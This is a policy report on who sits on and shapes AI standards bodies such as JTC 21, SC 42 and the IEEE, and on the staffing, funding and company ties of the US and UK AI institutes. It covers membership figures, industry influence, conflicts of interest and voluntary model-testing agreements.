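| France | Not given | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 50% | About 20% | 2% (two people) |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

These figures are more reliable than the count of 143 because they are based on published member lists. However, they cover only three of the 34 member countries, and national bodies that publish their members may differ from those that do not. The "corporate" category also includes companies with different interests. About a quarter of the British committee came from large corporations or multinationals, and roughly another quarter came from the rest of industry.

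Civil society has few representatives in all three. Britain has only two civil society members. The Observatory found more branches of Philips than civil society organisations on the Dutch committee.

The French list had several people each from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM, and the British list also included all four companies. Three of Gornet's interviewees had seen people from one company act together while representing different countries. One of them described seven hands going up within ten seconds to object to a proposal. This is so similar to the Observatory's story of seven people with one line manager that both may come from the same witness. But the other two interviewees also described the practice, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on one person.

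### Registered members and active ones

Most people on these lists do not write standards. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write. One expert told Gornet they thought around 15 people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups, and another spoke of a "hard core" of two or three who turn up everywhere.

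The others mostly monitor the work by reading the emails, downloading the drafts and telling their employers what is coming. That can be valuable to a company, but it gives it little influence over the text. Attendance is also a poor guide to who writes the text. More than 160 people joined the committee's plenary in Stavanger in May 2025, in person or online, according to ETUC, but few of them can have been drafting clauses.

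The estimates of five and 15 are individual impressions, and Gornet's date from 2024, before many new experts joined. If they are roughly right, the composition of the whole committee is a poor guide to who writes the standards. In a group of 15, three new people could turn an industry majority into a minority. Neither the Observatory nor Gornet broke down the active group by employer.

Industry people probably make up a larger share of the active members than of the lists, because companies can pay someone to do the work full-time. One academic Gornet interviewed had up to 11 hours of meetings a week between the European and international committees, and sometimes followed two at once on two computers. Academics also get little credit for a standard, because published standards don't name their authors, and some told Gornet they were putting their careers at risk.

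But the Observatory, which is critical of the system, found that the few civil society and independent experts were very active in the working groups. According to the Commission, the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of the groups, while its environmental counterpart, ECOS, seems mainly to monitor. Counting one organisation each for consumers and the environment would therefore overstate how much anyone is saying about the environment.

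### Who holds the posts

Heads of national delegations have more influence than ordinary members. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, including Ireland's, according to the Observatory's 2025 investigation. Heads must keep to the agreed national position, but one of Gornet's interviewees explained that they have to improvise when debate departs from the agenda. Their tone can also sway others, and an expert told the Observatory that "you can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

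Microsoft's Dublin office also hosted the committee's plenary in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. These arrangements are weak evidence that the companies control the committee, although they look bad. As the Commission replied, the national body chooses the venue, and the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

Small Business Standards, the EU-funded organisation for small firms, convenes working group 2, so large companies do not hold all the important posts. The group is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and convening it is probably one of the most demanding jobs on the committee. According to ETUC, the group received more than 1,300 comments on its risk-management draft and more than 1,100 on its quality-management draft in 2025.

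Small Business Standards is hard to place in a count that separates industry from everyone else, because it represents small businesses, whose interests can differ from those of large companies. An expert from a small company told Gornet that small firms generally prefer standards that specify exactly what to do, while several interviewees thought that large companies wanted standards to be as vague as possible.

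A group's editor and convenor can also come from different interest groups. In January 2025 the editor for JTC 21's work on quality management was a Microsoft employee who had also edited ISO/IEC 42001, while the group's convenor represented small firms. Determining whether this affected the text would require comparing drafts.

Trade unions have led the inclusiveness group since it began in January 2023. Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC chairs it, and ETUC announced that Cezara Popovici of ANEC joined him as co-chair in spring 2025. Small Business Standards, the Commission, some civil society organisations and a few people from industry take part in its monthly meetings. Besides the survey, the group has produced a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and helped to organise a workshop where civil society groups could comment on the risk-management standard. It can propose ways to bring more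 people in, but it does not draft the standards, so leading it gives less influence over the criteria than convening a working group.

One expert told Gornet that the committee is so short of active members that newcomers who show an interest in a subject can quickly become editors or convenors. This expert had led a standard and felt they should not have, because they lacked the competence.

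## Who sits on the ISO/IEC and IEEE groups, and which countries are missing?

SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, has member countries on every inhabited continent, but most of its working groups have convenors from Europe, East Asia or the United States. Participants' employers are harder to identify because the committee's public documents list people's countries but not their jobs.

### The member countries

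Membership of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has more than doubled in six years. The committee's slides from 2019 list 22 participating and 14 observing countries, and an archived ISO page lists 31 and 16 for December 2020. By September 2025 there were 49 and 26, according to the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). About a third of the 75 are developing countries, according to the plan, but it doesn't show how many of those participate and how many only observe. Well over half of the world's countries are developing, so they are underrepresented on the committee.

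The table covers the 41 countries that were participating around 2024, using the World Bank's income groups. It counts Russia and Türkiye as European.

| Region | Participating countries | High income | Upper middle income | Lower middle or low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Africa | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| North America | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
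| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 28 | 6 | 7 |

Half of these countries were European. Ecuador was the only one in Latin America, and none were in West Africa, Central America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. At least eight more countries have since become participating members, so some of those gaps may have closed. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the active involvement of countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia makes SC 42 more legitimate, but Brazil was not among the 41. It may have been an observer or joined later.

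Countries outside the committee have no vote until the enquiry draft, when most of the drafting is over.

Belonging to a committee doesn't guarantee attendance at its meetings. Attendance records by country are hard to find for SC 42, but those of its parent committee, JTC 1, which covers all of information technology, give some idea. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists 27 participating countries for its November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, including three from Africa and two from Latin America. For the São Paulo meeting six months later, it lists 25, including two from Africa. Brazil was the only participating country from Latin America, with Peru as an observer. Ecuador was at the Chengdu meeting but is not on the list for São Paulo, even though São Paulo is much closer to Ecuador.

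SC 42 held its plenaries in Beijing, Sunnyvale, Dublin and Tokyo before the pandemic, and in Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi afterwards. None of these cities is in Africa or Latin America. About 250 people attend each plenary, half of them online, so distance matters less than it did, although time differences mean that some participants always have to join in the middle of the night.

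### Voting and drafting

A country that sends no experts to the working groups keeps its vote, but it is always reacting to what somebody else has written.

The editors' posts give a rough idea of who does the writing. In October 2020 the committee reappointed editors for 11 projects, which ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists by country:

| Country | Projects |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4 |
| Germany | 2 |
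| France | 2 |
| India | 1 |
| Japan | 1 |
| China | 1 |

Six countries therefore supplied all of these editors, when about 30 countries had a vote. The projects included the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989, the risk-management standard ISO/IEC 23894 and a technical report on bias. The list is six years old and leaves out any editors appointed at other meetings, so editors probably come from more countries now. India, for example, has since gained several.

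An organisation can also influence a text without having a vote. The OECD, a liaison organisation, proposed a project that is now part of SC 42's programme. MLCommons, another liaison, is a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and it reports that two SC 42 standards on testing AI systems now refer to them. This is the consortium's own account, and the references may not require anyone to use the benchmarks. Still, MLCommons may well have more effect on how companies test AI than a country that votes on every draft but sends nobody to the working groups.

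*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* instead criticizes SC 42's members for mostly lacking deep technical expertise in AI compared with government AI institutes. This is true of the national bodies, which deal with everything from toys to cement. It is less clearly true of the people they appoint, who include machine-learning researchers. SC 42 has more than 800 experts but does not publish their qualifications, so their number alone does not show whether they have that expertise.

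### The chair and the convenors

Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired SC 42 since its creation. His term ends in 2027, after about ten years as chair. The table lists the convenors of SC 42's working groups and of the joint groups it runs with other committees.

| Group | November 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational standards (WG 1) | Paul Cotton, Canada | Marta Janczarski, Ireland |
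| Data (WG 2) | David Boyd, United States | No change |
| Trustworthiness (WG 3) | David Filip, Ireland | No change |
| Use cases and applications (WG 4) | Fumihiro Maruyama, Japan | Nobuhiro Hosokawa, Japan |
| Computational approaches (WG 5) | Ning Sun, China | No change |
| Testing (joint) | Adam Leon Smith, United Kingdom | No change |
| Health informatics (joint) | Shusaku Tsumoto, Japan | No change |
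| Functional safety (joint) | Riccardo Mariani, Italy | No change |
| Natural language processing (joint) | Lauriane Aufrant, France | No change |
| Conformity assessment (joint) | Martina Paul, Switzerland | No change |
| Financial systems (joint) | Group not yet formed | Aditya Mohan, Ireland |

The partner committees supply their own convenors for some of the joint groups. In September 2025 these convenors came from the United Kingdom, South Africa, Australia and the United States. The South African, who helps run the group on natural language processing, was the only convenor from Africa, and there were none from Latin America.

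The most important change since late 2024 was in WG 1, which handles terminology and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), from the October plenary in Versailles, appointed Janczarski to the post for 2025 to 2027. An account based on the committee's November 2024 list would therefore have been out of date within two months.

Posts often stay within a country, though WG 1 is an exception. Ning Sun was secretary of WG 5 before succeeding another Chinese convenor, and Hosokawa was secretary of WG 4 before succeeding another Japanese one. In the data group, one American succeeded another. Promoting the secretary is convenient because they already know the work, but keeping posts within a country makes it harder for countries that joined recently to get one.

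Ireland, with a population of about five million, has three of the 11 posts in the table, more than any other country. The presence of American technology companies in Dublin may explain this, since Microsoft employees have headed the Irish delegation at JTC 21. But the lists of officers give only national bodies, not employers, so they can't confirm it. The number could also reflect the efforts of three individuals.

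### India's list of experts

India publishes the names, and usually the employers, of the experts it has registered with SC 42. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, from about May 2024, names 37 people. Sixteen worked for companies, including seven for Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and two for Infosys, both large Indian IT firms. At least five worked for the Indian offices of foreign companies, such as Intel and Samsung, and one for a state-owned engineering firm.

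Later that summer the Bureau of Indian Standards asked the experts whether they were still contributing. In an updated list for a meeting on 3 September, it recorded who had replied and proposed removing those who had not.

| | Registered | Kept as active | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Universities and colleges | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Public bodies | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Wadhwani AI, a non-profit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
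| People in a personal capacity | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| NASSCOM, the IT industry association | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DSF (the list does not spell out the name) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 15 | 20 |

The other two were a TCS employee who asked to leave and a professor whose status the list leaves open.

Company employees were 43% of the people registered but 60% of those still active. In JTC 21, industry's share of the work was also thought to exceed its share of the experts, but the evidence was mostly people's impressions. Here the evidence is a list, though it is short enough that a few replies could change the result. If three of the four people from Wadhwani AI had answered the email, the company share would have been 50%. Some of the 20 people who missed the August deadline may also have kept contributing.

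Neither version identifies anyone as coming from a trade union, a consumer organisation or a civil rights group. Wadhwani AI is a non-profit that builds AI tools, so its staff would have brought a developer's view as well as a charity's.

The number of people is only a rough measure of activity. One expert registered in a personal capacity stayed on in six groups, while several company employees each followed only one document. Five of the 15 active experts had edited a document or were editing one, and three of these five worked for companies (ABB, Intel and Infosys). The Infosys employee's project was about removing personal details from training data, a subject in which a large IT company has an obvious interest and considerable experience.

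A country can have a vote on a standard but nobody helping to draft it, as India did in the group on functional safety. Its only expert there, from an educational foundation, did not reply, and the Bureau noted that it needed to find people for the group. India has one of the world's largest software industries, so countries with only a few dozen AI specialists must find it much harder to cover the 61 projects that SC 42 had under way in September 2025.

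If the other countries' lists are similar, about 320 of SC 42's 800 experts are active. This is a guess based on one country, and the true number may be lower, because a body that cleans up its list this carefully may have fewer inactive experts on it than most.

### Companies, consumers and everyone else

No comparable list covers the whole committee. The business plan gives the number of countries, experts, liaisons and LinkedIn followers (more than 7,000), but not how many of the experts work for companies, universities or governments. The Observatory's method of searching LinkedIn might work for SC 42 too, with the same uncertainties.

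The often-cited figures for ISO in general come from *Who Develops ISO Standards?*, a 2004 survey by Mari Morikawa and Jason Morrison of the Pacific Institute, a research organisation in California. Industry was the largest group of participants, and non-governmental organisations made up about 3%. That is close to the 2% and 4% for civil society in the British and French AI committees, but the similarity may be a coincidence. The results depend on who answered, as with JTC 21's survey. The survey also came out 13 years before ISO and IEC set up SC 42, which now attracts far more public attention than most of ISO's work did in 2004, so it would be unwise to apply the 3% to SC 42.

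Liaison organisations are easier to count because ISO names them. SC 42 has 29, not counting ISO and IEC's own standards committees. Three mainly represent consumers, workers or civil society: Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Another, Small Business Standards, represents small firms. Seven are public bodies, such as UNESCO and the European Parliament. Most of the others represent an industry or a technical field, such as MedTech Europe, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers. Two of the three civil society bodies are European, as is Small Business Standards, so workers outside Europe who object to how an algorithm assigns jobs, for example, have no obvious liaison organisation to contact.

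In 2024 the committee's leaders listed the involvement of consumers and "societal" interests among their challenges. The 2025 plan lists this as successfully resolved, citing the OECD's project, a work plan with the World Economic Forum, some new areas of work and a 15% rise in member countries. The OECD represents governments, and large companies pay for much of the World Economic Forum's work, so neither is a substitute for a consumer organisation. The additional countries may send consumer experts or just more engineers. The plan does say elsewhere that widening participation will remain a challenge.

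*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, describes participation in AI standards as skewed, and mentions civil society groups, small firms and many delegations from the Global South.

### China and the West

China is now the most active participant across ISO and IEC, and has between five and 17 times as many leadership positions in their technical committees as it used to. Some Western countries, including the United States, have levelled off or declined. These findings come from the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), an Australian report that uses more than two decades of annual reports, web pages and other institutional records. It has the best data on China's growing role in standards, which worries many Western governments, but it covers ISO and IEC as a whole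 and does not single out AI.

Increases of this kind mean little without the starting number. A country that goes from three posts to 30 has increased its total tenfold, but it still has half as many as a country that has held 60 throughout.

The Centre therefore also compared countries' roles with several measures of their innovation output. By those measures, China's rise mostly reflects the growth of its economy and research, while European countries hold more than their share of roles. The Centre found no clear sign so far that China had captured or distorted the two organisations, though it thought this could happen in future.

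Whether a country is over-represented depends on what its share of posts is compared with. Innovation is a reasonable measure if a committee's purpose is to collect technical knowledge. Population is more relevant if the purpose is to represent the people who will live with the technology, and by that measure India, Nigeria and Indonesia have a stronger claim to additional posts than China or Europe does. ISO gives each country one vote regardless of either, which favours small countries.

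The general trend is a poor guide to AI standards. In SC 42, Americans chair the committee, run its secretariat and lead its data group, while China convenes one of the five working groups and none of the joint groups. Only one of the 11 projects in the 2020 list had a Chinese editor. By these measures, China's position is respectable but not dominant. The measures do not include how many experts China sends or how many proposals it makes, which the business plan does not break down by country.

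Even that breakdown might be misleading. According to accounts that the Centre cites, the Chinese state has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on the number of experts they send or proposals they submit, so some of those experts may be there mainly to help their companies qualify. The Centre wants the United States and Australia to use tax incentives too, by making clear that standards work qualifies for research tax credits.

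National totals also miss companies that take part through other countries. A Huawei engineer whom BSI appoints to SC 42 would count as British.

The Centre recommends that ISO and IEC publish more about votes, proposals and each participant's contributions. Outsiders can currently find out that a standard passed, but usually not how each country voted or whose comments changed the draft.

### The IEEE's AI ethics groups

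The IEEE has no national delegations. Its work on AI ethics began with *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations rather than a standard. More than 100 people contributed to the first version, published in December 2016. Critics found its contributors and the ethical ideas it drew on too Western.

The organisers responded by recruiting more people from Asia and other regions, and the second version, a year later, had about 250 contributors. It added a chapter on classical ethics, which began with the dominance of Western traditions and then discussed Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto-influenced thought. This was a real change, but a separate chapter is fairly easy to add, and an engineer could read the recommendations on data or safety without opening it.

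The 7000 series of standards grew out of this project. Academics and consultants led several of its groups:

- Ali Hessami, a systems-engineering consultant in London, chaired the group for IEEE 7000, on ethical concerns in system design. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, was its vice-chair.
- Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, chaired the group for IEEE 7001, on transparency.
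- Ansgar Koene led the group on algorithmic bias, which wrote IEEE 7003. He was at the University of Nottingham when it started in 2017, and later joined the accounting and consulting firm EY.

None of these four people worked for a large technology company when their groups began, unlike some who held posts at JTC 21. But all four were based in Europe, so the regional problem of the first *Ethically Aligned Design* remained, at least among the leaders. Counted by employer, Koene would be an academic in 2017 and a consultant by the time IEEE 7003 came out.

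Participants are easier to trace at the IEEE than at ISO. An IEEE standard normally lists the members of its working group and balloting group in the opening pages, and the main AI ethics standards are free to read. For projects with individual members, these lists leave out employers and countries. The minutes of some groups do record affiliations, so a patient researcher could do for IEEE 7003 what Gornet did for a working group of JTC 21. People who left the group early would probably not be on the final list, so the result would still leave them out.

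In 2022 ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as an international standard. National bodies voted on the adoption, but the text came from an IEEE group in which no country had a seat.

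## Who belongs to, staffs and funds the government AI institutes?

Companies made up just over half of the organisations in the NIST consortium when it began in 2024, but they do not vote on what NIST publishes. Officials decide that, so it matters who they are and where they used to work. The institutes also depend on AI companies to voluntarily give them access to unreleased models.

### Joining the NIST consortium

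In November 2023, NIST invited organisations to join its AI Safety Institute Consortium and gave them 75 days to apply (Federal Register, 2023). It received more than 600 letters of interest. NIST announced in February 2024 that the consortium was starting with more than 200 members, including companies, universities, non-profits and state governments. By March 2025 it had more than 280, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. That is roughly half the number that applied, though some of the others may have lost interest rather than been refused.

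In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and reopened applications. MeriTalk reported that existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the consortium's wider scope. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August, which suggests the consortium had been fairly quiet.

Each member normally signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under US law the laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay the partner, so members cover their own costs.

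They must also be able to contribute expertise, products, data or models, and expertise alone is enough. NIST has kept this condition almost word for word since 2023. In NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, the founder of Civic Hacker, a software firm, lists the firm's contributions as staff, software, prototypes and memos.

NIST's membership rules exclude individuals. A researcher who has found bias in CV-sorting software on her own time can contribute only if she persuades an organisation to name her in its agreement, because NIST requires members to name everyone who contributes, even informally. A group of rejected job applicants cannot join either if the group has no legal status.

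Other groups could meet the condition but would struggle to afford membership. A tenants' union, for example, may know a lot about how landlords use automated screening, and could reasonably call this expertise. But it would also have to sign a research contract and lend the consortium an employee free of charge. The EU, by contrast, helps fund the organisations that represent consumers and workers at JTC 21. The union might also think the invitation was not meant for it, since NIST's deputy director addressed the 2026 call to "technically capable organizations".

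Foreign organisations can apply, and NIST screens all applicants. It selects members from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis (NIST, 2026). This method is simple and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't balance interests. Companies could fill most of the places by applying first, because NIST doesn't cap each interest category as the IEEE does.

### The 2024 member list

The inaugural list from NIST gives the members' names but not what kind of organisation they are. It contains 224 different members, once a duplicate entry for Humane Intelligence is left out. Sorted by type, they divide as follows:

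| Type | Members | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% | Microsoft, Bank of America, Deloitte |
| Non-profits | 51 | 23% | RAND, METR, UnidosUS |
| Universities | 38 | 17% | Cornell, Ohio State |
| Trade and industry bodies | 14 | 6% | BSA, Frontier Model Forum |
| Public bodies | 4 | 2% | The states of California and Kansas |

Consultancies, law firms and banks count as companies in this table. Non-profit hospitals, research contractors and professional societies such as the IEEE count as non-profits, and each university centre with its own entry counts as one member. About ten members are hard to classify. Moving ten into or out of the first row would raise the company share to 57% or lower it to 48%.

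The 52% is close to the 55% that Corporate Europe Observatory found for companies and consultancies at JTC 21, but the Observatory's figure is a share of people, whereas the 52% is a share of organisations. Microsoft counts as one member, the same as a small consultancy, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, counts separately. The list does not show how many people each member sent or how much work they did.

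Most of the companies do not build large AI models. They include seven banks, the Big Four accounting firms, the tractor maker Deere and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. Their interests can conflict with those of AI developers. For instance, a bank that buys a model to assess loans may well want strict tests for the developer and lighter ones for its own lending.

At least seven of the non-profits mainly study the risks of advanced AI or how to govern it, including METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research. Three others, the Leadership Conference Education Fund, the National Fair Housing Alliance and UnidosUS, work on civil rights. The only labour organisation, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, was a provisional member. No general consumer organisation, such as Consumer Reports, was a member.

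More than 50 organisations joined between the publication of this list and March 2025. If 56 joined, the company share could have fallen as low as 42% or risen as high as 62%, depending on how many of them were companies. Members who have joined since May 2026 could have changed it again.

### What members can do

Members work with NIST in six task groups. One is developing templates for documenting AI models and data sets, and another deals with chemical and biological security. Members can propose methods and comment on drafts but do not vote on NIST's guidance. NIST can also set up separate groups for national-security research and choose who takes part, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

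The task group most directly connected to standards works on "zero drafts" about testing and evaluating AI. A zero draft is a preliminary text that NIST prepares with outside groups and then submits to a standards body. Consortium members could have considerable influence through this work, since the first draft of a standard tends to shape the later debate. A company's employee could help write the zero draft in the consortium, and a colleague could then defend it in an ISO/IEC working group. NIST has also asked the public for comments on zero drafts, so non-members can influence them too.

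Members give up some freedom to speak. The amended agreement contains a short description of the consortium that they may use in public, and NIST tells them in its FAQs to make no further statements about it. They can repost NIST's announcements, but they must send any op-ed to NIST for clearance, presumably only if it is about the consortium.

The rule is probably meant partly to stop companies from using their membership as advertising, since the approved text includes a statement that NIST does not endorse products. But it also makes it difficult for a civil rights group to tell the public that a task group ignored its evidence. A large company loses less, because it can usually complain to officials in private. The restriction also seems to conflict with NIST's earlier promise that the consortium's work would be open and transparent.

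### Two disputes at NIST

In December 2023, before the consortium had started, members of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research for the new AI institute. They objected that NIST had not announced a competition for the funding, and they thought that much AI safety research was self-referential and had faced too little criticism from other experts.

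Politico identified the expected recipient as the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. NIST replied that it was exploring options for a competitive process. One practical reason to choose RAND was that it already had people studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. But a competition would have shown whether anyone else could do the work equally well.

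The second dispute was over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI and then founded the non-profit from which METR later separated. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the appointment. His critics feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes, would compromise NIST's objectivity.

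The Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Its announcement cited his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method companies use to train chatbots. His non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, had also tested models for dangerous abilities, which was much of what the institute wanted him to do. Few people had comparable experience, and most of them had probably worked with the same companies or funders.

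The critics in both disputes were worried about shared beliefs and funders. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may prioritize tests for biological weapons over tests for bias in hiring, whoever employs her. A count of companies and non-profits would not reveal either dispute, because the table lists both RAND and METR as non-profits.

### Who runs the US institute

The US institute, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It has also had trouble keeping a director.

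Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had been a White House economic adviser, and she joined Anthropic after leaving the institute in early 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, but replaced him before he finished onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

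Fall resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting director (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). There was still no permanent director in early November.

Burns left because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Commerce Department did not confirm this, and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. If the ties were the reason, the objection could have been a conflict of interest, since he would have supervised tests of his former employer's models. It could also have been political, because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk.

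In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the institute six months earlier. The officials' names are not public.

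Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account in November, though they described the reporting as informal. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. The institute has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders now have few findings from which to judge its independence. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

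### Staff and conflicts of interest

The UK AI Security Institute has recruited even more openly from AI companies. In 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had previously worked at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that became the institute, was a technology investor with stakes in AI companies. When the government appointed him in 2023, it announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models (large general-purpose models).

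Governments probably cannot avoid hiring former AI company staff altogether, because the companies that build the most advanced models have trained many of the people who know how to test them. A former OpenAI researcher, for example, may have useful inside knowledge of which weaknesses companies tend to overlook, but may also have friends at OpenAI, own shares in it or hope to return.

US law is stricter about testers' shares in AI companies than about their friends there. A criminal statute forbids federal employees to work on matters that affect their own finances, so a tester with OpenAI shares must generally sell them or let other staff test OpenAI's models, unless she gets a waiver. Selling can be difficult if the company is private. Under a separate rule, for a year after leaving a company, she should stay out of matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person would doubt her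 impartiality, although ethics officials can make an exception.

Burns could therefore have become director and left decisions about Anthropic to someone else. But Anthropic is one of the leading developers, so he would have had to step back from a large part of the institute's work.

These rules are weaker on future employers. A US official must stay out of matters affecting a company while she is negotiating for a job there, but she may hope for the job long before negotiations begin. In Britain, former civil servants may need approval to take a new job for up to two years after they leave.

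People can also join the US government on secondment. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, state governments and certain non-profits lend staff to federal agencies, but it does not cover ordinary companies. An agency could use it to borrow a computer scientist from Cornell but not one from Google, though the Cornell scientist might have a research grant from Google.

Outsiders can check only some of the institute staff's ties to companies. The public can obtain the financial disclosures of the most senior US officials, but those of many other employees are confidential. A tester's former employer is usually easy to find online, but it is harder to find out whether the tester still owns shares in it.

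### What the companies provide

The US institute tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. According to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), the agreements gave the institute access to new models before and after release so it could assess their capabilities and risks and help develop ways to reduce those risks.

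Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two older agreements have been renegotiated and continue, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Of the five companies, only xAI was missing from the consortium's 2024 list.

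Under the 2026 agreements, developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The word "may" leaves the choice to the developer. Testing only the public version would show how well a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, but the model might still be able to explain it if someone later finds a way around the refusals.

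In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework under an order that asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published the framework in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check, for example, how much time the testers would get or what they could publish afterwards.

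Because access is voluntary, the companies have some power over the institute. The institute cannot afford to build an advanced model of its own on $10 million a year, and a developer that dislikes its findings could presumably stop cooperating. Officials who want to test a developer's next model therefore have a reason to avoid a public dispute over its current one.

The companies benefit too. Government testers may know classified details about weapons that a company's staff do not, and a developer can tell customers that the government has examined its model. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and support. OpenAI may have asked because it values the tests or because it prefers a friendly tester to a regulator.

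The UK institute also relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, and it has raised money from the companies whose models it tests. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Anthropic was among the backers, and Amazon Web Services offered computing credits, which let researchers use its data centres for free. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when OpenAI committed £5.6 million and the fund reached about £27 million.

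The money goes to outside researchers rather than the teams that test the companies' models, so OpenAI is not paying for tests of its own models. Still, a researcher who depends on the fund may hesitate to criticise its backers, and the institute may not want to lose a partner that supplies both money and models. But the British government pays for most of the institute's work, and the institute has a large enough budget to manage without OpenAI's contribution.

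### The international network

Ten governments and their institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

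China and India were not among the ten, and neither was Brazil or any other Latin American country. Kenya was the only African member and the only developing country. Membership is much narrower than in SC 42, where both China and India have a vote. The network's members compare testing methods and run joint tests. The network does not adopt formal standards, but a method that ten governments already use would be a strong candidate for a later standard.

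The tests sometimes cover languages spoken by people whose governments are not members. In a joint exercise published in 2025, members tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Telugu, which is spoken mainly in southern India.

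## Has membership changed what the AI standards require?

Membership has probably changed some AI standards, but outsiders can rarely prove it. The best-documented dispute was over whether a standard that a Microsoft employee had edited could be used for the AI Act, and the companies that reportedly wanted to use it lost.

Showing that a member influenced a standard requires evidence that the member sought a change, that the text then changed, and that it probably would not have changed without the member's efforts. Suppose a consumer group asks JTC 21 to require yearly bias tests for CV-sorting software, and the next draft requires them. This meets the first two conditions, but if the European Commission had already told the committee that the Act requires regular testing, the group may have made no difference.

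Committee papers could settle many such questions, but CEN and CENELEC keep them private. The European Commission defended this to the European Ombudsman, arguing that experts' contributions and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing preparatory material would harm the two bodies' commercial interests. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

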